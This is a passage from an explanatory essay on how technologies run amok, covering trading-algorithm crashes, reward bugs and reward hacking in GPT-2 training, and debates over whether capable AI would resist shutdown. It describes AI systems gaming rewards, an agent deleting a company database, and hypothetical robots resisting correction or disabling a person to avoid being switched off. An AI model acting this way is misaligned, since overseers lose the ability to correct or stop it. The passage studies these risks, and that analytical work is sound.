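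Morris meant to break into the computers, so the break-ins were misuse. The court upheld his conviction because the law required intent to gain access, not to cause damage. But Morris did not want the computers to crash, and tried too late to prevent it. If the total damage counts as serious, the worm also ran amok in the weak sense.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 3.9 per cent at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 573 points, or about 5.5 per cent, in the next five minutes.

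Officials from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they found that an investor was using a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Each minute, the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.

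Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, so this rule would often be sensible. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts among themselves. The officials found that in 14 seconds these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold faster in response. Leaving other trading aside, its sales would grow from one minute to the next whenever each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading, because 9 per cent of 11 is roughly one.

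By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 contracts sold by investors who were reducing their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors adding to their holdings had bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, with the price at its lowest point of the day, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). When trading resumed, more buyers appeared and the price began to rise, even though the program went on selling until 2:51.

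This is good evidence that the pause helped, though with only one case we can't rule out that buyers were about to return anyway. Many individual shares still kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a penny. Most prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The Flash Crash is therefore a borderline case of running amok, like the stuck accelerator if the driver shifts into neutral just in time.

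Later research made it harder to blame the crash on high-frequency traders suddenly changing their behaviour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual E-mini trades on that day and the three before it, and found that the most active of these traders kept to the same pattern as prices fell. Their ordinary trading became dangerous when combined with a very large seller's. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he planned to cancel, to mislead others about demand. He later pleaded guilty. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but economists still disagree about how much they contributed to the crash.

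### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a program that was extremely fast but not strictly a runaway process. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

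The old code divided a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still had the old code. The new software also reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders, and without the counter it did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

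Knight's $460 million loss from 45 minutes of trading averaged just over $10 million a minute, although the firm did not know the full loss until it had disposed of the shares. The server traded at a roughly constant speed, so the damage was the rate of loss multiplied by the time people took to stop it. While trying to fix the problem, staff accidentally increased that rate by removing the new software from the other seven servers. Those servers also contained the old code, and more orders triggered it.

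Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If these positions grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second, so a program that stopped trading at the limit could have prevented almost the whole loss. A second technician checking the installation might have prevented all of it.

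These failures support the sceptic's view that bad management causes such accidents. Knight's trading system still ran amok in the weak sense, because the loss was serious, nobody intended it, and the staff were trying to stop it. Investors had to rescue the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped and could live on natural materials, they might destroy all life on Earth in days. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

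The arithmetic is correct, since ten hours allow 36 doublings and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion, but the formula holds only if nothing runs out. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth within two days, but bacteria run out of food first. Heat is another limit. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that machines consuming the living world quickly would give off enough heat for people to detect them. Machines slow enough to avoid this would need about 20 months, giving people much more time to find them in other ways.

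Drexler largely withdrew the warning about accidents. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing with molecular machines does not require a machine that can copy itself and survive on its own. A factory could hold its tiny machines in fixed positions and supply them with special materials. It could make parts for a second factory, so that production grew exponentially, but nothing in it could move about or feed on plants. A machine that could do so would be difficult to build and offer a manufacturer little benefit.

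Phoenix and Drexler did not rule out such a machine. They wanted governments to ban it, but worried more about weapons made with nanotechnology. Somebody could still build a self-copying machine on purpose, but that would begin as misuse. The original argument failed because it assumed that useful machines would need the abilities that made them dangerous.

### Breakers, delays and limits on copying

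A process can escape control without a goal or intelligence. Steam bubbles have neither, and the E-mini program followed one simple rule. The lack of both also makes such processes easier to stop, because they do not work around obstacles. The E-mini program did not sell elsewhere during the pause, and the Morris worm did not search for the renamed compiler.

Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, have a mixed record. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the officials' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short if important news broke. American regulators then introduced longer pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 there were more than 1,200 of these pauses, which made it harder for traders to work out what some investment funds were worth.

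A circuit breaker can add to the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China began closing its stock markets for the rest of the day whenever prices fell 7 per cent. Investors who expected a closure had a reason to sell before it came, and their selling pushed prices closer to the limit. The markets closed early twice in four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

An emergency measure also has to work in the conditions where people will need it. At Chernobyl, the shutdown rods were most dangerous when the operators had withdrawn them completely, and at Knight, removing the new software exposed the old code on seven more servers. Engineers could have found both problems by testing or analysing the emergency measures in advance. Limits on copying are simpler, because they can work without anyone noticing the danger or reacting in time. If Morris's worm had really stopped at one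 copy per computer, most of the computers it infected would have kept running.

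## The difference between a malfunction and a wrong goal

The fourth claim about technology running amok is that machines could have goals that people oppose, whereas runaway processes need no goal. A machine has a wrong goal if it reliably works towards an outcome that its makers or users did not want. For example, a missile that follows a friendly ship through every turn and hits it has a wrong goal, while one with a jammed fin has malfunctioned.

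People talk about goals loosely, though, as when they say that a printer is refusing to print or that a plant wants more light. To decide whether a machine has a goal, we need a test that can rule out machines like printers.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to the historian Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In it, they tried to define purpose by looking only at how an object behaves towards its surroundings, regardless of what is inside it.

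"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching a target. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands are not moving towards any final state. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, because it fires just as well without a target. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, because the torpedo senses how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error. This is negative feedback, which a thermostat also uses.

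By this test, a thermostat therefore has a purpose, and so does a homing missile. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in steps. It also has a purpose if it can see the results of its actions. For example, when asked to repair a program, it might run tests, read the errors and edit the code until the tests succeed. A model that writes a single answer and never sees what happens next is more like the snake in the essay, which strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim.

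Feedback can also go wrong without changing the goal. If a light-seeking machine overshoots and then overcorrects, it swings further each time and misses the light. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with patients whose cerebellum is damaged. These patients have the right goal, but they control their movements so poorly that they spill a glass of water before it reaches their mouths.

The test is broad enough to count a thermostat as having a purpose, though few people would worry about what a thermostat's purposes are. It is also hard to apply when the thing sought is missing. Someone searching an empty drawer for their keys surely has a goal, but no signal comes from the keys. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was "relatively vague" but thought the concept too useful to give up.

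### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that something has goals if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its design. Few people can predict a chess program's moves that way, but anyone who knows chess can predict many of them by assuming that the program is trying to win. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

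Assuming that a thermostat has a goal adds almost nothing to our ability to predict what it will do. "It is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts no more than "it turns the heater on below 20 degrees". The assumption is more useful for a homing missile, because a pilot who knows nothing about its circuits can predict that it will turn when the aircraft turns. It is most useful for a language-model agent. Nobody can work out what an agent will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it, but a user who knows its task can often make a good guess, though the guess fails when the agent loses track of the task.

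One problem with this view is that even a rock can seem to have a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Assuming that the rock is trying to stop the water gives correct predictions, because it behaves just as it would if it had that goal. The paper uses this example against a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, which counts something as an agent if an objective gives a short description of its behaviour. The rock looks like an agent because that approach considers only what a system actually does.

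### Whether the machine would have acted differently

As a remedy, Kenton and colleagues propose asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. An agent would choose its actions differently, while a rock in a pipe would stay where it was even if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

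0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. A mouse that keeps going right was not choosing its direction for the sake of the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test on its own. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Similarly, if a mechanic reverses the wiring of an ordinary homing missile's fins, the missile will steer further and further from its target.

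A language-model agent is harder to classify. Reinforcement learning makes a program more likely to repeat whatever scores well. Kenton and colleagues say that a program produced this way generally fails the test once training ends, because its rules no longer change. The training process passes, since it would have produced a different program in a different environment. But if a user tells a language-model agent that the "delete" command now copies files, the agent may well change what it does without any more training. There is therefore a better case for saying that the agent has a goal of its own than for saying that the missile does.

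The test can also reveal goals that nobody wrote down. Critics worry that recommendation systems push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. To prevent this, some researchers had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from the records of past users. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although no engineer had asked for that.

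We can mostly tell whether a machine might run amok in the strong sense by blocking its usual route to an outcome and seeing whether it finds another. The guard robot finds another route, but Boeing's MCAS software does not.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test is awkward for a language model, which may work steadily at a task for an hour and then drift. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a scale in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some objective than by assuming that it chooses at random. A mouse scores high if it reliably heads for the likelier square and zero if it wanders. The team also criticised *Discovering Agents*, which two of them had worked on. They showed that researchers can draw the same causal model in two ways, and that the earlier method detects an agent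 in only one of the drawings.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately and pick the largest number from a list, but guesses when asked for the tallest block. It has the abilities the task needs but is not using them. The distinction matters because a model that fails at a harmful task may be incapable of it or may not be pursuing it, and only incapacity is likely to disappear as models improve.

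*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the sceptical view that whether a system has goals depends on who is observing it. This view has some merit. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the researcher includes. But observers who disagree about how to describe the guard robot can still agree on whether it will lock the next door.

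### Whether the goals are only human ones

Some experts accept that AI systems behave as if they had goals but deny that the goals are the machine's own. This disagreement appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous reasons in between. Of the 272, 125 said they had expertise in the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. On average, experts put the chance of this causing a catastrophe within five years at about 17 per cent if nobody adds new safeguards, and 9 per cent with practical ones. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other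 experts.

The comments show that the experts disagreed about what they were estimating. One wrote that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model" and that AI has no goals of its own. Another called this an "inflexibly anthropomorphic" reading and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's working database while carrying out a step in its own plan. On this view the agent was pursuing a goal, even if it did not acquire that goal as a person would. A third thought that many narrow systems with small misalignments, doing economic and social damage, were more likely than a single superintelligence. The experts did not vote on the question, so we don't know how common each opinion is.

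The sceptics are right that many of these goals come from people. A person also chooses a missile's target, and that matters a great deal when we ask who is to blame. It matters less to the ship's crew, because the missile will follow them whoever chose the target. Training can also copy people's values badly, and in one case it reversed them, so the word "imprinted" is misleading when it suggests a faithful copy.

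### A malfunction that produced a wrong goal

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. People read four possible continuations and picked the best. The team trained a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices and score new text. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write text that scored higher.

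A model that pursued the score alone would drift into incoherent text. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximised

r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original models, respectively, write it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result is a model that writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two continuations, their scores differ by 2, and β is 0.5. The trained model should then be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to write the higher-scoring one.

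While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The mistake replaced e^(r/β) with e^(−r/β). In the example, the model would become 55 times as likely to write the worse continuation.

Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Meanwhile, the raters' low scores probably made things worse, because they helped the reward model recognise explicit text, and the reversed sign then rewarded the language model for writing more of it.

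Nobody suffered serious harm, so the model did not run amok. But the case breaks any simple division between malfunctions and wrong goals. The cause was a malfunction, since the program did not do what the team had specified. The result was a wrong goal, since training worked competently towards the text that people rated worst. "Malfunction" describes how the trouble started, and "wrong goal" describes what the system then worked towards, so a system can have either, both or neither:

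| | No wrong goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Something malfunctioned** | The Therac-25's timing error | OpenAI's reversed sign |
| **Everything worked as specified** | The Mars Polar Lander's early engine shutdown | The guard robot |

Bad data can have a similar effect without any coding mistake. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training an advanced reward model on just 1,000 harmful examples from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven others. The same data reversed the underlying language model's preferences less completely. Developers use reward models to train other models, so an unnoticed reversal could spread to them.

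Some engineers use "fault" for both columns of the table. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, begins with fictional "robots run amok", including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has a secret mission and a standing policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, it drops the policy and kills the crew. Atkinson lists such goal conflicts among the fault modes of autonomous machines, and argues that no practical planning program can be guaranteed to detect all of them in advance. This is a good warning, but the word "fault" suggests that something in HAL broke, when its planning program might have worked exactly as specified.

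### Reward hacking

A system can also get a high score from a training signal or test without doing the task the score was meant to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it requires no malfunction.

The same OpenAI team found a mild example when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The model's summaries consisted of whole sentences copied from the source 98 per cent of the time for news articles and 71 per cent for Reddit posts. Raters preferred them to human-written summaries in 84 per cent of cases for the articles and 96 per cent for the posts, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. According to OpenAI, the raters wanted to work quickly, and they could do so by choosing whichever summary copied from the source.

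Copying had an advantage, because sentences lifted from an article usually stay true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's news summaries and found 29 accurate. They therefore suggest that the model may have found the easiest way to be accurate, or may have learned to satisfy hurried raters. On either explanation, the score was a flawed requirement, because the instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

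Later reward models have the same weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers, such as length. These features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour what people slightly disliked. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to pad its answers.

Reward hacking can leave a trained model with a habit rather than the goal of a high score. Suppose raters reward copying. A model with a habit of copying and a model that seeks high ratings would then behave identically. If the raters began to punish copying, the first would go on copying until further training changed it, while the second would find out what the raters now liked and do that.

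### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an AI system fails, we can learn something about the cause by giving it the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of the error in AI models is consistent, as it would be if they were pursuing the wrong goal, and how much is random. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

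Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around their average. The study defines error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

Suppose several machines are aiming at 0:

| Where the machine lands | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
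|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| On 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| On 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| On 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine that always lands on 2 and the one that lands on 2 or −2 have the same total error, but only the first behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong place. The last machine has the smallest error and the highest possible incoherence, so an incoherent machine is not necessarily bad.

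The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave when safety is at stake. Models generally attempted each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests the code passed.

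The clearest finding was that failures became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions need more reasoning, which could partly explain this, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

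Among the Qwen3 models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent as those of small models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

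Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, running amok in the weak sense is the more likely danger. But they limit this conclusion because their tasks had clear right answers, so training had not pointed the models at the wrong target. Bias can arise because a model misses the objective its developers gave it or because they gave it the wrong objective, and greater ability removes only the first kind. A machine mistakenly told to aim at 2 will hit 2 more precisely as it improves, so its variance will fall to zero but its error will stay at 4. The researchers worry that the second kind of bias would come to dominate wherever people specify objectives badly.

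A consistent error also need not involve a goal, since a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has only learned a wrong fact. The measure can also miss a wrong goal that appears only occasionally. Suppose an agent does its job in 98 runs out of 100 and in the other two works skilfully towards something harmful. If we score each run 0 for success and 1 for failure, the average is 0.02, so bias² is 0.0004 and variance is 0.0196. Error-incoherence is 98 per cent, even though the agent pursued its harmful aim coherently in both bad runs. This does not undermine the finding about longer reasoning, which held between answers of similar accuracy, but a high incoherence score is weak reassurance when one bad run could do serious harm. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones can stay on a task for much longer.

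### Why the remedies differ

Averaging repeated attempts reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If we average 16 shots from the machine that lands on 2 or −2, the variance falls from 4 to 0.25, but the average for the machine that always lands on 2 is still 2. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. They note that this method is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because it usually can't go back and try again. For example, an agent that deletes a database on its first attempt can't average that attempt with others.

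Redundancy has the same limitation. If a model has random faults, three copies of it will often give different outputs, which alerts people to a problem. But three copies of OpenAI's reversed model would all have written explicit text, and a majority vote would have approved it. Using models from different companies might help, but Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models make increasingly similar errors as they become more capable.

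A wrong goal is also harder to repair than a malfunction. Once engineers find a malfunction, they can restore the machine to its specification. Correcting the sign in OpenAI's code would not have changed the model that had already learned from the reversed reward, so the team would have had to train it again. To repair the guard robot, which has no broken part, its owner would have to change what it ranks highly, and the robot might obstruct the change.

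To detect a steady wrong goal, people need a standard independent of the machine and of the score that trained it. OpenAI's raters had one, because they could see that the text was the opposite of what the instructions asked for, but they had no way to act on it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every rater the equivalent of the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

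## The argument that capable machines would act against human wishes

The language model that OpenAI trained on a reversed reward had a wrong goal, but it could not stop its engineers from replacing it. Many researchers expect a more capable machine with a wrong goal to try to prevent its replacement, and some think it would succeed. Two computing pioneers had an early version of this dispute in the journal *Science* in 1960, long before anyone could test it on a real machine.

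### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. His main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). The program scored each possible move by adding up numerical weights for features such as pieces won and freedom to move. Between games, it reviewed its record and adjusted the weights to match the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that learning machines partly escape their makers' control because the makers no longer understand many of the steps behind a decision.

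Wiener was just as worried about speed. People can stop a machine only if they learn in time that they need to. Wiener compared people who learn too late to patients who have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. The owner of an automated bottle factory might set it to produce as much as possible and go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

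Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so commanders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under the game's rules but destroy the country. Wiener likened this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to have given it the purpose we actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

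Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what has been put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer wrote. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers covering the dispute presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines taking over.

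Samuel was right that the checkers program had no will, so it could not turn on its maker out of spite. But by allowing for subsidiary intentions, he conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed. Samuel told the program to win, and the program calculated the value of each feature of a position itself. The guard robot derives the aim of locking the door from the aim of guarding the building in much the same way. An aim derived from the programmer's instructions can still surprise or injure the programmer.

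Wiener's article also proves less than people sometimes claim. The bottle factory does nothing to protect its power supply, and its owner could switch it off at any time during those six months. Wiener came closest to the modern worry when he compared machines to slaves and argued that no slave can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. But a slave is a person with interests of their own, and the comparison assumes, rather than shows, that machines would have such interests too.

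Samuel and Wiener never agreed. In later comments on one of Wiener's calmer papers, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". But both thought the fault lay with people. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness".

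### The argument today

Later writers gave a reason why a machine might resist its owner without having any interests of its own. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to get more computing power to help it win.

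Staying on would be an instrumental goal for this robot, meaning one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones: survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we cannot count on a machine becoming kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

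Put together, the modern argument has five premises:

1. The objectives that people give to capable AI systems, or that the systems acquire in training, will be imperfect.
2. Capable systems will pursue these objectives competently in situations that their developers did not foresee.
3. For most objectives, it is useful to stay switched on and gain resources.
4. A system that pursued these instrumental goals could defeat people's attempts to correct it.
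5. The resulting harm would be grave.

There is plenty of evidence that objectives are imperfect, including the copied summaries that OpenAI's hurried raters preferred. There is also some evidence that systems competently pursue the wrong thing in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that earned its reward in a simple video game by reaching a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the far right, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to run right rather than to reach the coin, and its training scores could not have revealed the difference.

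The rest of the argument depends much more on reasoning than on observation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources or continued operation could help a system reach some other objective, but say this depends on the system and its constraints. They deny that every capable AI must seek power, and they warn that evidence for one step in such an argument is not evidence for the others.

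In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated probabilities for the six premises of a similar argument. The estimates were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming that the earlier premises were true. Multiplying them gives about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, although Carlsmith judged only two of the premises less likely than not. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. One weakness of this method is that splitting a story into more steps tends to lower the product if people slightly underestimate the probability of each step. Even so, the example shows that someone can find most of the argument plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

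### Counting outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim that most objectives favour staying on. Suppose, for example, that a robot can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then reach any one of three others. If we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes at random from the same distribution, each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best. There is therefore a three in four chance that the best outcome requires staying on.

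We can check this by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the other three outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with this kind of symmetry, the best strategy for most ways of assigning rewards keeps more options open. In many environments, this means avoiding shutdown. The robot stays on because the outcome it ranks highest is probably one it can reach only while it is on, and the proof does not require it to fear death or enjoy power.

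The theorem applies to a robot that always chooses the best strategy for its reward, and training does not produce such robots. A trained model picks up habits that earned rewards in the past, as the program that ran to the right did. For this reason, Turner has since warned readers against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained models.

The example also treats shutdown as a single outcome, which suits a robot whose goal concerns only its own next actions. The guard robot's goal concerns a building, which can have as many different futures after the robot is turned off as before. For such a robot, the number of outcomes matters less than how much the robot can influence them. A robot that is on can lock a door, so it would usually still rank staying on higher, unless it predicted that its owner would guard the building better.

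### Which goals are likely

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list. Gallow asked which choices a perfectly rational agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to favour. Such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. The last two tendencies fit Bostrom's argument and Turner's theorem. But Gallow found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the three tendencies give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

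Gallow's more basic objection is that nobody chooses a machine's goals at random. We cannot predict what a real machine will do from a claim about most possible goals unless we know which goals its developers are likely to give it. Suppose that nine times in ten, developers succeed in building a robot that ranks shutdown highest whenever its owner asks for it, and that the tenth robot has random goals. The chance that a robot's best outcome involves resisting is then 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent. If the developers succeed 999 times in 1,000, the theorem still holds, but the chance falls to less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

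Defenders of the argument can answer that the goals developers choose are not neutral either. Companies want agents that persist with long tasks, so they reward them for getting past obstacles, which can include an off switch. Companies also run many copies of each model, so one bad design could be in use everywhere at once. This is a fair reply, but defenders who make it give up the claim that mathematics alone makes resistance likely. The dispute is then about what training does, and on that question Gallow and the people who run experiments on AI models agree.

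### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue instead that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. In his view, people compete for dominance because their ancestors evolved by competing, and engineers have no need to build the same urge into a machine. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019, saying that intelligence does not by itself make an animal want to dominate others, any more than horns do.

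This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but not to Omohundro or Bostrom, who also separate intelligence from goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in an online debate with LeCun that year. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, but it has a button that would disable that person first. Pressing the button makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the robot's best strategy is to press it, even though it gets no reward for having power over people.

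LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards. They could, for example, add a penalty for harming or obstructing people. Suppose the rewards for the robot with four outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its designers subtract 0.25 from any reward it gets by resisting shutdown. The chance that resisting is still the best strategy falls from 75 to 50 per cent. A penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 27 per cent, and a penalty of 1 removes it. Penalties below 1 do less if the machine has more to gain. With 99 outcomes on the "on" side, a penalty of 0.25 leaves a 74 per cent chance.

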